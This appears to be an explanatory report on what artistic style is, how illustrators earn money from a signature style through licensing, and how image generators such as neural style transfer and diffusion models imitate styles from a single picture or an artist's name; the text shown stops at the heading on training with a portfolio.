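# Artistic style, authorship and creative labour under generative AI

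## What is an artist's style, and what is commercial art?

Commercial art consists of images made to a client's brief, for pay. Commercial artists illustrate articles, book covers and advertising campaigns, and design characters for games and animated films. Many of them, especially illustrators, get work because clients want their particular style, but copyright law does not protect style itself.

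Since 2022, anyone has been able to make pictures in many styles with generators such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. A generator is an AI model that makes images or text from a prompt, which is usually a written description of what the user wants and may include an artist's name. Developers train the model on a very large number of existing works, adjusting its internal numbers until it can produce new works that fit a description. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of works such as one artist's portfolio, can aim a model at a single style. Whether a generator can really copy an artist's style, and what the artist loses if it can, depends partly on what a style is.

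### What an art director recognises

Deanna Donegan, a senior designer at the New Yorker, needed a picture of the rapper Action Bronson for a story about his new cooking shows. She gave the job to JooHee Yoon, an illustrator and printmaker who did not usually do portraits. Donegan said in AIGA Eye on Design's *The New Yorker's Senior Designer on What She Looks Out For* that she still knew Yoon was the right person.

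Some of what Donegan recognised in Yoon's work is easy to identify. *Illustrator Profile* (Newman, 2016) describes a hand-crafted feel and bright, graphic colours, which Yoon gets by combining prints and drawn elements on a computer. But nobody, including Donegan, could have predicted the Bronson portrait from that description. She liked that Yoon treated even plain topics in ways the art director would never have thought of. She was betting that something in Yoon's earlier pictures would carry over to a new one, of a kind Yoon seldom made.

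Yoon's own account fits the bet. In *JooHee Yoon*, a 2015 Inkygoodness interview, she described a "fundamental way I approach image making" that runs through all her pieces, so that they look as if they belong together whether she draws, screen-prints or works on the computer.

### Constant form, in a person or a group

In a widely used definition from 1953, the art historian Meyer Schapiro described style as "the constant form" in what one artist or a group makes. He added that the word sometimes also covers other things that stay the same, such as the work's expression. *Copying style, Extracting value* (Porquet, Wang and Chilton, 2025), a study of how four New York illustrators reacted to AI copies of their work, uses this definition as a provisional starting point.

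They are right to be cautious, because "constant" is too strong. The illustrator Abigail Halpin worked digitally and in bright colours until about 2013, when she got tired of the monitor and moved to watercolour, coloured pencil and a muted palette. In *You Do You*, she tells beginners that their style will change as soon as they think they have achieved it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1975) argued in *The Status of Style* that a feature can belong to a style when it is merely usual, or even when it is rare, provided that it hardly ever appears in anyone else's work. He thought that no fixed catalogue of stylistic features was possible, and that people show their grasp of a style by sorting works correctly, often without being able to explain how.

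Schapiro's formula covers both individuals and groups, a difference that matters financially in the illustration trade. An individual style belongs to one artist. When clients and audiences associate it with that artist's name, as they do with Yoon's, it is a signature style. A group style may belong to a period, such as the Baroque, or to a school, such as the painters around Giotto. A house style belongs to a studio or publication, and the artists it hires have to follow it regardless of their own inclinations. The art historian Ernst Gombrich's example, in *Style* (1968), is the style sheet that tells a publisher's authors how to quote the title of a book. Animation studios similarly issue sheets that fix a character's proportions so that many people can draw the same character.

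Not every publication has a strict house style. The illustrator Dan Krall told The Freelance Creative (2014) that The New Yorker has no distinct look overall, although he did see a general preference for clean, shape-driven pictures. Donegan could therefore hire Yoon for Yoon's own style, whereas a studio with a strict house style would have wanted to know how well Yoon could draw in someone else's.

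### A list of features or a way of choosing

We can describe a style by listing the features its pictures share, such as Rococo's florid ornament, lively movement and asymmetrical patterns, or by describing how the artist arrives at such features. The philosopher Richard Wollheim argued in 1979 that a list is adequate for periods and schools, which historians mark out for their own purposes, but not for an individual's style. Davies (2005) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Art, Style and Genre in* that Wollheim wanted a "generative" conception of individual style, in which a style is something real in the artist's psychology that helps to cause the features a viewer sees.

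Wollheim called the mechanism a style process and gave it three parts, which Riggle (2015) illustrates in *Personal Style and Artistic Style*. The first part is the concepts a painter uses to think about her resources, such as outline, lighting or edge. The second is rules for using them, such as avoiding outlines, keeping the light even, sticking to earth tones, and making edges soft but defined. A higher rule may unify these, for instance that the canvas should be simple and clean. The third part is a disposition to act on the rules. Riggle suggests, half seriously, that a set like this might have played a role in Giorgio Morandi's still lifes.

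The difference between the two descriptions shows up as soon as an artist has to draw something new. One of the illustrators whom Porquet and colleagues interviewed had no animals in her work. If somebody asked her for a zoo, she said, she would "literally convulse and say No". Suppose that she took the job anyway. Someone holding only a list of her features could give the elephants her palette, her paper grain and her kind of shadow. But the list has no entry for elephants. It leaves open whether to show the whole animal or just a foot, how far to distort it, and whether the cage matters more than what is inside. She would have to settle all that herself, and on the generative view she would settle it by the same habits that produced her earlier pictures. (It might still be a bad elephant. She joked that it would be.)

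Another illustrator in the study had faced this problem in practice. A client liked her picture of a city and asked for the same thing in a close-up of a train. She said she had to work differently on the train to get the same feeling. If she is right, keeping a style constant can require changing some of the features on the list. This is one artist's account of her own work, but it is hard to see how a list of features alone could explain it.

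Goodman adds that subject matter can itself be part of style. He imagines two historians of the same period, one who writes about battles and one who writes about social change. He argues that they differ in style even if their prose does not, because choosing a topic is part of how each writes about the period. An illustrator interviewed by Porquet seems to agree. When her school held an exhibition of self-portraits, everyone else showed a face, but she drew herself holding herself in her own hands. She said she did not know how to convey her style in just a face.

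Riggle argues that Wollheim's account is incomplete. He imagines an art student who learns to paint in a thousand different ways, none of which appeals to him as his own. The student has the concepts and the rules but still has no style. The philosopher Jenefer Robinson's view that style expresses personality could explain what he lacks, but Riggle objects that a neurotic painter can make serene pictures. He suggests instead that an artist's style expresses the ideals she has for her art. His version suits commercial artists better, since an illustrator can draw cheerful pictures of a subject without feeling cheerful about it.

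An artist can make stylistic choices without deliberating. Gombrich thought that style required a choice among alternatives, so a builder who puts up a bicycle shed without considering any other design is not expressing himself through it. Goodman denied that the choice had to be conscious, because style depends on what the work shows, whether or not its maker is aware of it. In *Developing my own style*, for example, the digital artist Loish recalls that other people noticed her style before she did.

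Style is the recurring features and ways of choosing that make works recognisable as one artist's or one group's. The definition includes both because viewers can only recognise a style through features they can see, and an artist can only extend it to new work through some way of choosing. Style imitation means making new work in an existing artist's style, by hand or with a generator. It may capture more of the features than of the ways of choosing.

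### Something inside the artist, or something in the air

Many illustrators talk about style as part of themselves. The picture-book illustrator Marloes De Vries, whom Porquet and colleagues quote, tells her readers that a style is "already in you" and takes form with practice. Halpin describes filling sketchbooks, finding out what she loved to draw and what bored her, and developing what felt like her own way of interpreting the world. Yoon has said she tries to make pictures that seem true to her.

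Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, because people tend to flatter themselves about their originality. Recruitment for Porquet's study provides better evidence. The researchers approached seven illustrators about training a model on their work, and three refused. One was not interested in the topic, and the other two felt that watching a machine easily reproduce their life's work would be too confronting. Two people are not many, but their reaction suggests that they saw their style as more than a sales technique.

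The opposing view is that styles are social and that artists mostly pass them on. In an interview, the illustrator and anthropologist Julien Posture compares styles to "viruses and bacteria" that move through people and time, with artists as their vessels (Posture and Shapton, *Ways of Seeing*). Loish puts it more mildly, calling her style a mixture of the influences that inspired her when she began to draw.

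Yoon's own history supports this view, although she talks of pictures that seem true to her. In 2010, as a student, she came across a 1959 book of French fairy tales illustrated by Roger Duvoisin, as she recounts in *The Illustrator's Eye* (The Horn Book, 2023). Duvoisin used preseparation, in which the artist draws a separate black-and-white layer for each ink and the full picture appears only when the printer lays the inks over one another. Yoon signed up for every printmaking course she could fit in, and all five of the picture books she had made by 2023 use some form of the technique. She chose a method that the presses of the time had required of Duvoisin's generation. So a good part of what an art director can recognise in her pictures probably comes from one older artist and the limits of mid-century printing.

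She is not unusual. For *From Style Replication to Style Exploration*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten professional illustrators and concept artists (who design the look of characters and settings for games and films) based in East Asia. The artists started with other people's work that they admired, analysed its colour, linework and shapes, imitated it, and used what they had learned in their own drawing. Audiences also influenced their styles. One artist used more bold, saturated strokes because fans kept praising them.

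Philosophers have taken the social view much further. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artistic style* (1998) attributes to Michel Foucault the view that a unified style is only a device readers use to construct an author, so style has no reality of its own. This is hard to reconcile with Donegan's bet on Yoon, which concerned a picture nobody had seen and which Donegan judged a success.

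The milder social view holds that an artist's materials come from other people, while the selection and the years of practice are the artist's own. This is compatible with most of what illustrators say about identity. Even Posture admits to one rule in all his work, which is to make images that remind the viewer they are images. Wollheim would readily have recognised that rule as part of a style process. Illustrators also keep some constancy in their work because the trade rewards it, a reason that talk of inner selves leaves out. Posture says that since a doctoral scholarship began paying his bills, his style no longer needs to be "cohesive and legible for clients".

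### The people and contracts of the trade

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed 378 professional artists, using a definition broad enough to include illustrators, graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists. Commercial artists, in the usual sense, are paid to make pictures for a client's purposes. The client might be a magazine, a book publisher or a drinks company.

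An art director chooses the artist and guides the work, and the client rarely deals with the artist directly. Donegan has described much of this job as matching illustrators to pieces, and says that when she reads a piece, one illustrator usually comes to mind at once. She finds people on Instagram, through promotional emails and on visits to art schools. For one section of the magazine, she tried to use somebody new every week. The illustrator sends sketches, the art director picks an idea and asks for changes, and the illustrator makes the final picture. In advertising and branding, a studio usually takes the client's brief, works out a concept and hires the artists. Some illustrators also have an agent, who finds jobs and negotiates terms for a share of the fee.

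Most illustrators of this kind are freelancers, who work job by job for many clients. Others are salaried employees of a studio, games company or publisher, and draw what the employer assigns, often in a house style. According to Porquet and colleagues, studios that wanted to save money had employees imitate freelancers' styles long before generators existed, at a fraction of what the freelancers would have charged.

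Freelancers and employees also differ in what they own. A freelance illustrator normally keeps the copyright and licenses a picture for a stated purpose, time and territory. A magazine might buy the right to print a portrait in one issue in North America. If a brewery later wanted that portrait on a label, it would have to pay the artist for a separate licence. Under a work-for-hire arrangement, the client or employer is the legal author and owner from the start, so the artist cannot charge for later uses. Porquet and colleagues report that freelancers see more and more of these contracts, and that artists who sign them cannot show the work in their portfolios. This makes it harder for them to get new work, because art directors find artists by looking at their pictures.

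### What political economy asks

Political economy is the study of how power and property shape the way people produce things and share the proceeds. For a trade like illustration, it covers who controls the work, who owns the result, and who gets the income.

Control, ownership and income can belong to different people. Donegan decided that the magazine would run a portrait of Bronson, and Yoon decided how to approach it. Towards the end they negotiated over whether to add or remove some signs and how stoned Bronson should look, and both compromised, so they shared control. Ownership would depend on the contract, and income on the fee and any later licences. An employee with a relaxed boss may have more creative freedom than Yoon had but own none of the work.

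Porquet and colleagues apply these questions to style itself, which they treat as a form of labour from which clients can extract value. Their evidence comes from four illustrators, and they say openly that they want to support freelance artists in their struggle. Still, their approach shows why style is an odd thing to sell. A licence covers a picture, but no contract transfers the way of working that produced it, so Yoon takes that with her to the next client. The features of her style stay on the printed page, where any other artist can study them, as Yoon once studied Duvoisin's, and where a developer can collect them to train a generator.

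## How does a style earn an artist a living?

Copyright does not protect a style, so an illustrator can charge only for permission to use each picture, not for the style itself. Her style earns her money indirectly, by attracting clients and raising what they will pay.

### From portfolio to licence fee

An artist usually starts by showing pictures that clients can see for free. In a survey of 1,261 illustrators about their work in 2017, 53% named Instagram as the most important channel for their business (Brewer, *This illustrator surveyed 1261 illustrators about pay, workload, clients, contracts and more*). An audience there can affect an artist's fees as well as the number of enquiries. One artist in a British survey negotiated £75,000 for three months' work with a big brand and credited the rate to a large Instagram following (The Art Newspaper, *UK artists earning as little as £7500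 per year says new report*, 2024).

Published work also acts as a portfolio. Porquet and colleagues report that many illustrators make most of their income from branding and advertising, which pay far better than magazines. The National Union of Journalists' suggested minimum fees show a similar gap. London Freelance's *Illustrations and cartoons* lists them as £100 to £150 for a magazine picture and £300 to £380 for a quarter-page picture in public relations material. An illustrator may therefore earn more from branding work that a magazine portrait leads to than from the portrait itself.

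An illustrator should find out what a picture is for before she names a price, the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, advises in Design Week's *Tips on getting paid fairly as a freelance illustrator*. If a client asks for a rough figure, the illustrator should offer to quote for specific uses, since she cannot price uses she doesn't know about. A postcard for a small florist should cost less than billboards for a fashion chain, a month's use less than three years', and use in one city less than worldwide use. The client's size also matters, because bigger companies have bigger budgets, although they don't always admit it. The illustration agency Folio Art's *Guide to copyright and licensing* divides the price into two components, the cost of making the picture and the terms of the licence.

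The contract then records those terms. The Association of Illustrators' *Illustrator Commissioner Agreement* has blanks for the territory, the length of the licence and the permitted uses. It also has a box to tick if the licence is exclusive, meaning nobody else may use the picture for that purpose.

Territory alone can change the price of a drawing a good deal, as the union's suggested fees for books show:

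| Where the book will sell | Jacket | Quarter-page picture inside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK only | £600 | £75 |
| UK and Commonwealth, except Canada | £650 | £90 |
| Worldwide in one language, except the USA | £700 | £90 |
| All Europe, or the USA | £690 | £160 |
| Worldwide in all languages | £920 | £180 |

World rights raise the price of a jacket by about half and more than double the price of the small picture. These are minimums, and the Association of Illustrators has often found higher rates in its own surveys.

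Selling a client the full copyright "basically triples the final fee", according to one of the roughly 400 illustrators surveyed for Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026). She added that she often avoids the subject and charges less than she should.

Few illustrators set their prices by the day, although artists and clients tend to talk about day rates. Of the 342 who told Creative Boom how they charge, 174 quote a fee for the whole project and only 41 quote by the day. Several pointed out that an artist who has drawn for thirty years would earn less for a job under a day rate because they finish sooner.

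### What the premium has to pay for

Suppose a drinks company wants one picture for a year's advertising in the UK, and the drawing takes three days. A competent illustrator with no particular following offers to make a generic image for £1,050, which is three days at £350, the median day rate among the UK illustrators who gave Creative Boom a figure. The company instead pays £2,100 to an illustrator whose style its customers recognise. The time and the licence terms are the same, so the extra £1,050 is a premium for the recognised style.

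Agents take 30%, according to one veteran in the survey, which would be £630 on this job and leave her £1,470. If the generic illustrator has no agent, she earns only £420 more than he does, though her agent may have found her the job. Over fifteen such jobs a year, her style brings in an extra £6,300.

Developing the style also took unpaid time. Suppose she spent 110 days a year on it for three years. If she could have earned £100 a day in a casual job, those 330 days cost her £33,000, which would take a little over five years of premiums to recover. At £350 a day, the cost would be £115,500, or more than eighteen years of premiums, but few beginners could have sold all those days to clients at the full rate.

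Many people put in the practice and never develop a style that clients will pay extra for, which lowers the expected return. If one in three succeeds, the three together spend £99,000 worth of time for one of them to earn the premium, and that artist would need nearly sixteen years to earn that much extra. Many of them would have drawn anyway for pleasure, so the calculation overstates how much extra income is needed to make the practice worthwhile.

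Whether the premium counts as rent depends on whether the illustrator has already developed her style. Rent is income above what is needed to keep a supplier in the trade, earned because what they supply is scarce or unique. Once she has her style, she would presumably go on drawing for £1,050 a picture if she had to, so the whole premium is rent. Three years earlier, though, the hope of a premium was part of what made the practice worthwhile. Economists since Alfred Marshall have called such income quasi-rent, meaning a return on an investment that someone has already made and cannot undo. A client who bargains her down to £1,050 still gets the picture, but the next student has less reason to spend three years developing a style.

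The illustrator can also earn money from the licence without doing any more drawing. If the drinks company renews for a second year at half the original fee, she gets £735 after the agent's share, more than she gained from her premium on the first job. A generic picture can earn a renewal too, but the company could replace it more easily.

### Why a client pays more

The simplest explanation is product differentiation. In the 1930s the economist Edward Chamberlin described markets where each seller has a small monopoly over its own version of a product and competes with sellers of near substitutes. In the textbook version, a seller who wants the most profit chooses a price *P* so that

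(*P* − *c*) / *P* = 1 / *ε*

where *c* is the cost of doing one more job and *ε* is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of her jobs that she would lose by raising her price 1%. For the illustrator, *c* is the £1,050 that she could earn in the same three days on generic work. If we leave the agent out, half of her £2,100 fee is markup, which implies an elasticity of 2. Now suppose that several other artists learn to draw rather like her, and the elasticity rises to 5. Her best price falls to about £1,310, and the premium from £1,050 to about £260.

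This formula shows how competition affects a premium, but it fits soap better than illustration. It assumes one price for everybody, while illustrators quote separately for each client and use. One of Creative Boom's respondents would charge an indie band much less for a T-shirt than a company like Apple for something that drives its revenue. The formula also assumes that buyers know what they are getting, but clients commission a picture before it exists. Another economist, Kelvin Lancaster, treated products as bundles of characteristics, which would make a style a bundle of colours, lines and textures. This has the same problem as any list of features, because the client is paying for choices the illustrator has yet to make.

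In *The Art of Rent*, the geographer David Harvey defines monopoly rent as the extra income that people can get over a long period from exclusive control of something tradable that is in crucial respects unique and non-replicable. He takes an example from Marx, a vineyard whose wine is so good that it sells at a monopoly price. The owner can collect the rent by selling the wine, without selling the land. An illustrator's style works in much the same way, since she keeps it when she sells pictures to clients.

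Harvey thinks that a product's uniqueness depends partly on what people say about it. French winemakers appeal to *terroir*, their particular mix of land, climate and tradition. An Australian winery replied with claims about its nearby lakes and iron-rich soil. The American critic Robert Parker ignored such claims and scored wines by taste, and Bordeaux producers were so afraid of the effect on prices that they sued him. Harvey concludes that monopoly claims are as much "an effect of discourse" as a reflection of the product. Illustrators who talk about a personal voice make the same kind of claim, even when they sincerely mean it.

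The phrase "exclusive control" fits the illustrator poorly. A landowner can keep other growers off a vineyard, and French producers have fought to keep others from using names such as champagne. The illustrator controls her labour, her own name and the copyright in each picture, but others are free to try to draw like her. Harvey writes that the easier a thing is to market and imitate, the less it can support a monopoly rent. A vineyard owner can also hire someone else to make the wine, whereas only the illustrator can make a new picture of her own, so it is hard to say how much of her fee is rent on the style and how much is pay for skilled work.

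In *Valuing the Unique*, the French sociologist Lucien Karpik examines how buyers choose among what he calls singularities, such as novels, fine wines and doctors' services. These goods have many dimensions, no common measure and uncertain quality, so buyers cannot simply compare them and calculate. They rely on "judgment devices", which include guidebooks, critics, labels and personal networks. Zalio (2008) explains in *The Economics of Singular Goods*, a review of Karpik's book, that competition over quality matters more in such markets than competition over price.

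Illustration has many such devices, from agents' lists to follower counts. In the 1980s, American agencies used thick printed directories in which illustrators bought space. In a reader comment on The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), one veteran remembers telling the cartoonist Mort Drucker to buy a spread and wait for the phone or fax to ring. Zalio points out that such devices create scarcity by cutting an unmanageable number of candidates down to a few. A listing therefore made an illustrator scarcer than equally good illustrators outside the directory.

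Karpik's theory seems to fit magazine work best. The union's suggested magazine fees depend on each magazine's budget. If real fees do too, an art director knows roughly what she can pay before she chooses an illustrator, and a good reputation would bring an illustrator more commissions at much the same fee. The theory is less useful for explaining how a client and an artist split the money when the fee isn't set in advance. Zalio worries that its focus on the moment of exchange may obscure labour and production. The 330 unpaid days, for instance, have no obvious place in the theory.

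The economist Sherwin Rosen argued in his 1981 theory of superstars that small differences in talent can produce very large differences in income. In his model this happens because the more talented sell more output, as Perri (2014) notes in *Substitution and Superstars*. A singer can sell the same recording to millions of people, but an illustrator who works every weekday and spends three days on each commission can finish fewer than ninety a year, however good she is. If she is fully booked and her rival is booked half the time, she sells only twice as much as he does.

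Perri offers a different model, in which lesser performers are imperfect substitutes for stars, the result of the work is uncertain, and pay per job also rises faster than talent. This seems closer to the situation of a publisher who needs one good cover and cannot replace an excellent illustrator with two passable ones. Rosen's original mechanism fits the licence better than the commission, because the drawing takes three days whether the drinks company prints it on a thousand bottles or ten million. The artist shares in the larger sales only if the licence fee rises with use.

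Rosen's argument also depends on some agreement about who is better. Karpik would object that a woodcut-like portrait and a soft watercolour can't be ranked on a common scale. But he too finds that price differences between singular goods grow towards the top of the hierarchy. He calls this the "principle of disproportion" and applies it to Burgundy wine and footballers.

### What illustrators earn

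Most illustrators earn far less than superstars. For CREATe's *New Report* (2024), researchers at the University of Glasgow surveyed 1,451 UK visual artists. Among those whose main occupation was art, the median income from self-employed work was £12,500 a year, compared with £34,963 for the median UK worker. Illustrators had the same £12,500 median, and painters about £7,500. Women typically earned 40% less than men, a gap that matters in illustration because about 61% of the illustrators were women. More than 80% of the artists described their sources of income as unstable or very unstable.

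At £350 a day, £12,500 is about 36 days' work. The two figures come from different surveys a couple of years apart, and the researchers may have counted income differently from the way illustrators quote it. Still, the comparison suggests that many illustrators lack paid days more than they lack a decent rate. Day rates also vary much less than one would expect from talk of superstars. The middle half of the 90 UK illustrators who gave Creative Boom a usable figure charged between £280 and £450, and 9% charged more than £500. So a style probably earns much of its money by getting the artist hired more often, or through licences, which a day rate doesn't show.

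American figures show the spread of earnings more clearly. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1013.00* reports 2025 government data on fine artists, including illustrators. The bottom tenth earned $31,630 or less, the median was $55,490, and the top tenth earned $144,210 or more. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026) uses the same data to compare nine creative occupations and finds the widest spread among fine artists. A small number of high earners pull the mean up to $73,150. But the government collects these wages from employers, so the figures leave out freelancers, who are most of the people selling a signature style. The figures also don't separate illustrators from painters and sculptors.

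The best-known survey of illustrators is *State of Illustration, 7th Edition* (2025) by Hireillo, a company that promotes illustrators to clients. It uses answers from about 1,500 artists, illustrators and other creative professionals. According to The Daily Cartoonist, median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but falling for part-timers. *Hireillo's new State of Illustration 2025 report points to decline* (2025), published by downthetubes, reports that fewer respondents were working full-time in 2024 than in 2022 and that significantly more were earning less.

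Those results could mean that some people are doing well and many are struggling, but they are hard to interpret. Median full-time income goes up if the worst-paid full-timers leave, even if nobody gets a pay rise. The company gathered the answers over several years, and more than a third of the participants came from non-English-speaking countries, where fees may be quite different. The respondents were also not a random sample. The illustration blog Muddy Colors described an earlier edition as a survey of mostly the company's own artists.

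Visual artists were poorly paid before image generators existed. In Brewer's report on 2017, 69% of illustrators felt they could not earn a sustainable living from their work. The Glasgow researchers found that visual artists' median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. In CREATe's *Visual Artists in Today's Economy*, one of the team attributes this to several causes, including cheap tools and platforms that let far more people sell pictures while demand failed to keep up. He calls the result a winner-takes-all market. But the decline may not go back much further than 2010. *Copyright Contracts and Earnings of Visual Creators* (2011), a survey of 5,800 British designers, artists, illustrators and photographers, found less change over the previous decade in most fields than expected.

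Artists may earn little even when their market is doing well. Williams (2026) reports in *UK Comics Creators Research Report 2026* that British comics have been selling better, but almost 90% of the comics creators who earn money from traditional publishing do not make the national living wage from their work.

These surveys don't record how distinctive anyone's style is, so we can't use them to estimate the premium for a distinctive style. Part of the spread must come from differences in hours, location and luck. Creative Boom found that illustrators who felt fairly paid charged a median of £425 a day, against £280 for those who did not, but the difference could reflect better styles, better clients or more confidence in asking for higher rates.

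### What a signature style costs its owner

Clients who recognise an artist's style know what to ask for, and they may keep asking for the same thing. The New York illustrator whose client wanted her city picture again, as a train, also described a brief for thirty images in two weeks, plus animation. She finds unfamiliar jobs uncomfortable and often dislikes her first sketches, but says this is how she discovers something new and how her work changes. A client who only wants repeats pays her for work that doesn't help her develop. After the interviews, some participants removed pictures from their websites because these showed an outdated version of their style, which is a reasonable precaution when clients base their requests on what they see there.

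The opposite danger is that a style may go out of fashion and clients may stop asking for it. The veteran who had advised Drucker concluded from the decline of the old directories that "it was all fashion and fashion changes". When digital tools made smooth curves easy, he thought all the work in the directories had begun to look alike, so he made his own drawing more primitive. This was product differentiation, and it shows that a style's premium can depend as much on what other artists are doing as on the quality of the work.

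An artist whose style suits only one kind of job also depends on the few clients who offer it. The American illustrator Bob Staake, in the same comments, credits his fifty-year career to working across magazines, books, advertising, animation design and greeting cards, so that when one market slowed another might pick up. These accounts come from people whose careers lasted, and Staake says he no longer knows what to tell young artists. His approach is also hard to combine with the usual advice to become known for one thing. A style that works on a greeting card may look wrong in a financial magazine, and the illustrator then has to adapt the style or go without the magazine's work.

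Late payment makes illustrators more dependent on their regular clients. In the 2017 survey, 21% of illustrators said they had been paid late for more than half their commissions. Someone with two regular clients can't easily risk losing either by complaining about it.

### Imitation before generators

Long before 2022, clients could get the look of a style in several ways without paying the artist whose style it was. One began with the moodboard, a collection of pictures that a design studio pulls from the internet to show a client a proposed direction. According to Porquet and colleagues, the pictures often come with no indication of who made them. They quote the design critic Elizabeth Goodspeed, who complains that visual cues used this way give "form without function".

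The missing name also affects the artist's income. A client who likes a picture in a portfolio can see who made it. When a studio puts that picture on a moodboard without the artist's name, it serves only as an example of a look, and the studio can give the job to whoever will produce that look for less. In Karpik's terms, the studio has removed the artist from the judgment device but kept her picture in it.

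Studios had their own designers imitate freelancers, which was often the cheapest option because the designers were already on the payroll. One commenter on The Daily Cartoonist remembers that by 1995 account directors at American advertising agencies "just walked down the hall" and had salaried art directors make the illustrations on a computer. He cites as proof that the directories shrank or vanished, which could have had other causes. Another commenter says he taught comics publishers to colour pages in Photoshop in the early 1990s, but they would not pay his page rate. They hired enthusiastic beginners at a third of the cost, and he went back to illustrating textbooks.

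Such imitation limits the fee because the client will pay the original artist no more than the cost of a copy plus whatever it expects to lose by using the copy. If the drinks company has a designer who costs £150 a day and needs five days to study the illustrator's work and make a passable imitation, the copy costs £750. The company will then pay £2,100 for the original only if it believes the original is worth at least £1,350 more to it than the copy. If it puts the difference at £500, the illustrator can get at most £1,250, only £200 more than a generic picture would cost. The same rule applies when a machine makes the copy, but the copy costs much less.

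Stock libraries license existing pictures to any customer. AIGA's *Use of illustrations* (2024), guidance from the American professional association for design, treats them as an option for designers who cannot commission something new, but warns that a client gets better assurances about quality and limited availability by licensing directly from the illustrator. Stock libraries probably put more pressure on generic work than on signature styles, because a company that just needs a picture of a glass of beer may be satisfied with a stock one. If they push down the price of generic work, however, they also reduce what a sought-after illustrator can earn from it after their style goes out of fashion.

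Nobody seems to have measured how much all this reduced illustrators' fees. The 2011 survey found little change over a decade when stock libraries and in-house copying were already common, which is evidence against a collapse. Incomes fell later, but the fall has too many possible causes to attribute it to imitation. One of the illustrators Porquet interviewed said that clients had always tried to "grab" illustration and had always done it badly, and that "there's a reason why we still exist". However, the interviews could not include any illustrators whom copying had driven out of the profession.

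Her explanation is still plausible. A designer can take the palette and texture from a moodboard, but a new subject raises the same problem as the zoo elephants did. Copying too closely is also risky, because taking a substantial part of a picture can infringe copyright, as the British Copyright Council explains in *Illustrations*. Recognisable characters are protected too. The council adds that people may consider copying a style unethical. A copy also comes without the artist's name or her followers, which the brand with £75,000 to spend was apparently paying for.

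Labour costs protected the original artist too. A studio had to find someone who could draw and pay for several days of their work on every new picture. Anyone who could convincingly imitate a good illustrator on subjects she had never drawn had skills that other clients would pay for, and so was unlikely to stay cheap.

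## What does a generator reproduce when it imitates a style?

A generator removes most of the labour of imitating an illustrator, but the quality of the imitation depends on whether the generator is given a single finished picture, the artist's name, or a portfolio.

### Matching a single picture

In 2016 Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge published a method now known as neural style transfer. It combines two pictures, such as a photograph of a street and a painting, into a third that shows the street in the painting's style. It uses a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. Each layer of the network contains many filters, and each filter responds to one kind of pattern, such as a diagonal edge or a patch of orange, wherever it appears in the picture.

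Let *F*(*i*, *k*) be the strength of filter *i*'s response at position *k* in the painting. If the layer covers *M* positions, the method computes, for every pair of filters *i* and *j*,

*G*(*i*, *j*) = *F*(*i*, 1) × *F*(*j*, 1) + *F*(*i*, 2) × *F*(*j*, 2) + … + *F*(*i*, *M*) × *F*(*j*, *M*)

The table of all these values is the Gram matrix, which represents the painting's style. An entry is large when two filters respond strongly in the same places, so a painting whose diagonal strokes are usually orange has a large entry for the filters that respond to diagonal strokes and to orange. The computer then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a rough image until the image's Gram matrices are close to the painting's and its responses in one of the deeper layers, which reflect the objects shown, are close to the photograph's.

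The formula adds up all the positions, so it loses where anything was. Suppose a painting has four positions, with orange diagonal strokes in the first two and nothing in the others. If every response is 1 or 0, the entry for orange and diagonal is 2. If the strokes were in the last two positions instead, the entry would still be 2. The deeper filters each cover a fairly large patch, so the matrix keeps local shapes such as a curl of thick paint. But it doesn't record the overall composition, or why the painter made the roof orange and the sky grey.

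### Using the artist's name

Most image generators that became popular in 2022 are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to a captioned picture and train the model to predict the noise, given the caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by the prompt. If thousands of captions contain the words "Van Gogh", the model associates the name with whatever those pictures have in common.

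Users soon took advantage of this. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025), Su, Shechtman and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 prompts from users of Midjourney, a commercial generator. About 15% named one artist and another 11% named several. The name has less influence when the prompt is long. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.57 against the artist's real work when the prompt was simple, and 0.48 when it was the kind of long description that real users write.

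In two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, naming an artist in the prompt often had little or no effect. Su and colleagues suspect the developers had filtered the training data, and think a user could still get the style by describing it. *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) also found that Stable Diffusion usually imitated Van Gogh better than Flux did. Newer generators therefore don't always imitate a style better, at least when the user supplies only a name.

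In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) built a tool called ArtSavant to find out how many artists a user can imitate this way. They collected about 91,000 pictures by 372 artists from the website WikiArt and trained a classifier to name the artist. It correctly identified the artist for 73% of the pictures it had not seen in training. They counted an artist's style as recognisable if the classifier got at least half of that artist's unseen pictures right, and 89.3% of the artists met this threshold. One exception was Palma il Giovane, whose paintings look much like those of other Italian Renaissance painters.

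They then gave three generators (two early versions of Stable Diffusion and a related model) prompts made of a painting's title and the artist's name. By the same majority rule, the classifier identified the intended artist in only 20.2% of cases, averaged over the three generators. For sixteen artists, however, the classifier attributed at least three-quarters of the generated images to the intended artist. These included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, as well as two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

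Moayeri and colleagues describe that fifth of the artists as at high risk of style copying. The figure is a poor guide to the risk for illustrators. It may be too low, because a user who generates ten pictures needs only one good one, which makes a majority rule too strict. The classifier was also trained on real paintings, so it may have failed on some generated images because of blemishes unrelated to style. The figure may also be too high, because artists with at least a hundred works on WikiArt are better known than most illustrators, whose names presumably appear in far fewer captions.

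A second classifier in ArtSavant treats a style as a list of features. It describes pictures using 260 terms for features such as medium, colour and brushwork, then looks for combinations that only one artist uses. For the French painter Gustave Loiseau, one combination was "landscape", "simple colors" and "impressionistic". The classifier identified the right artist from real work 61.6% of the time. A short list of features can therefore be enough to identify a painter, although nobody could paint a new picture in Loiseau's style from those three terms alone.

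### Training on a portfolio

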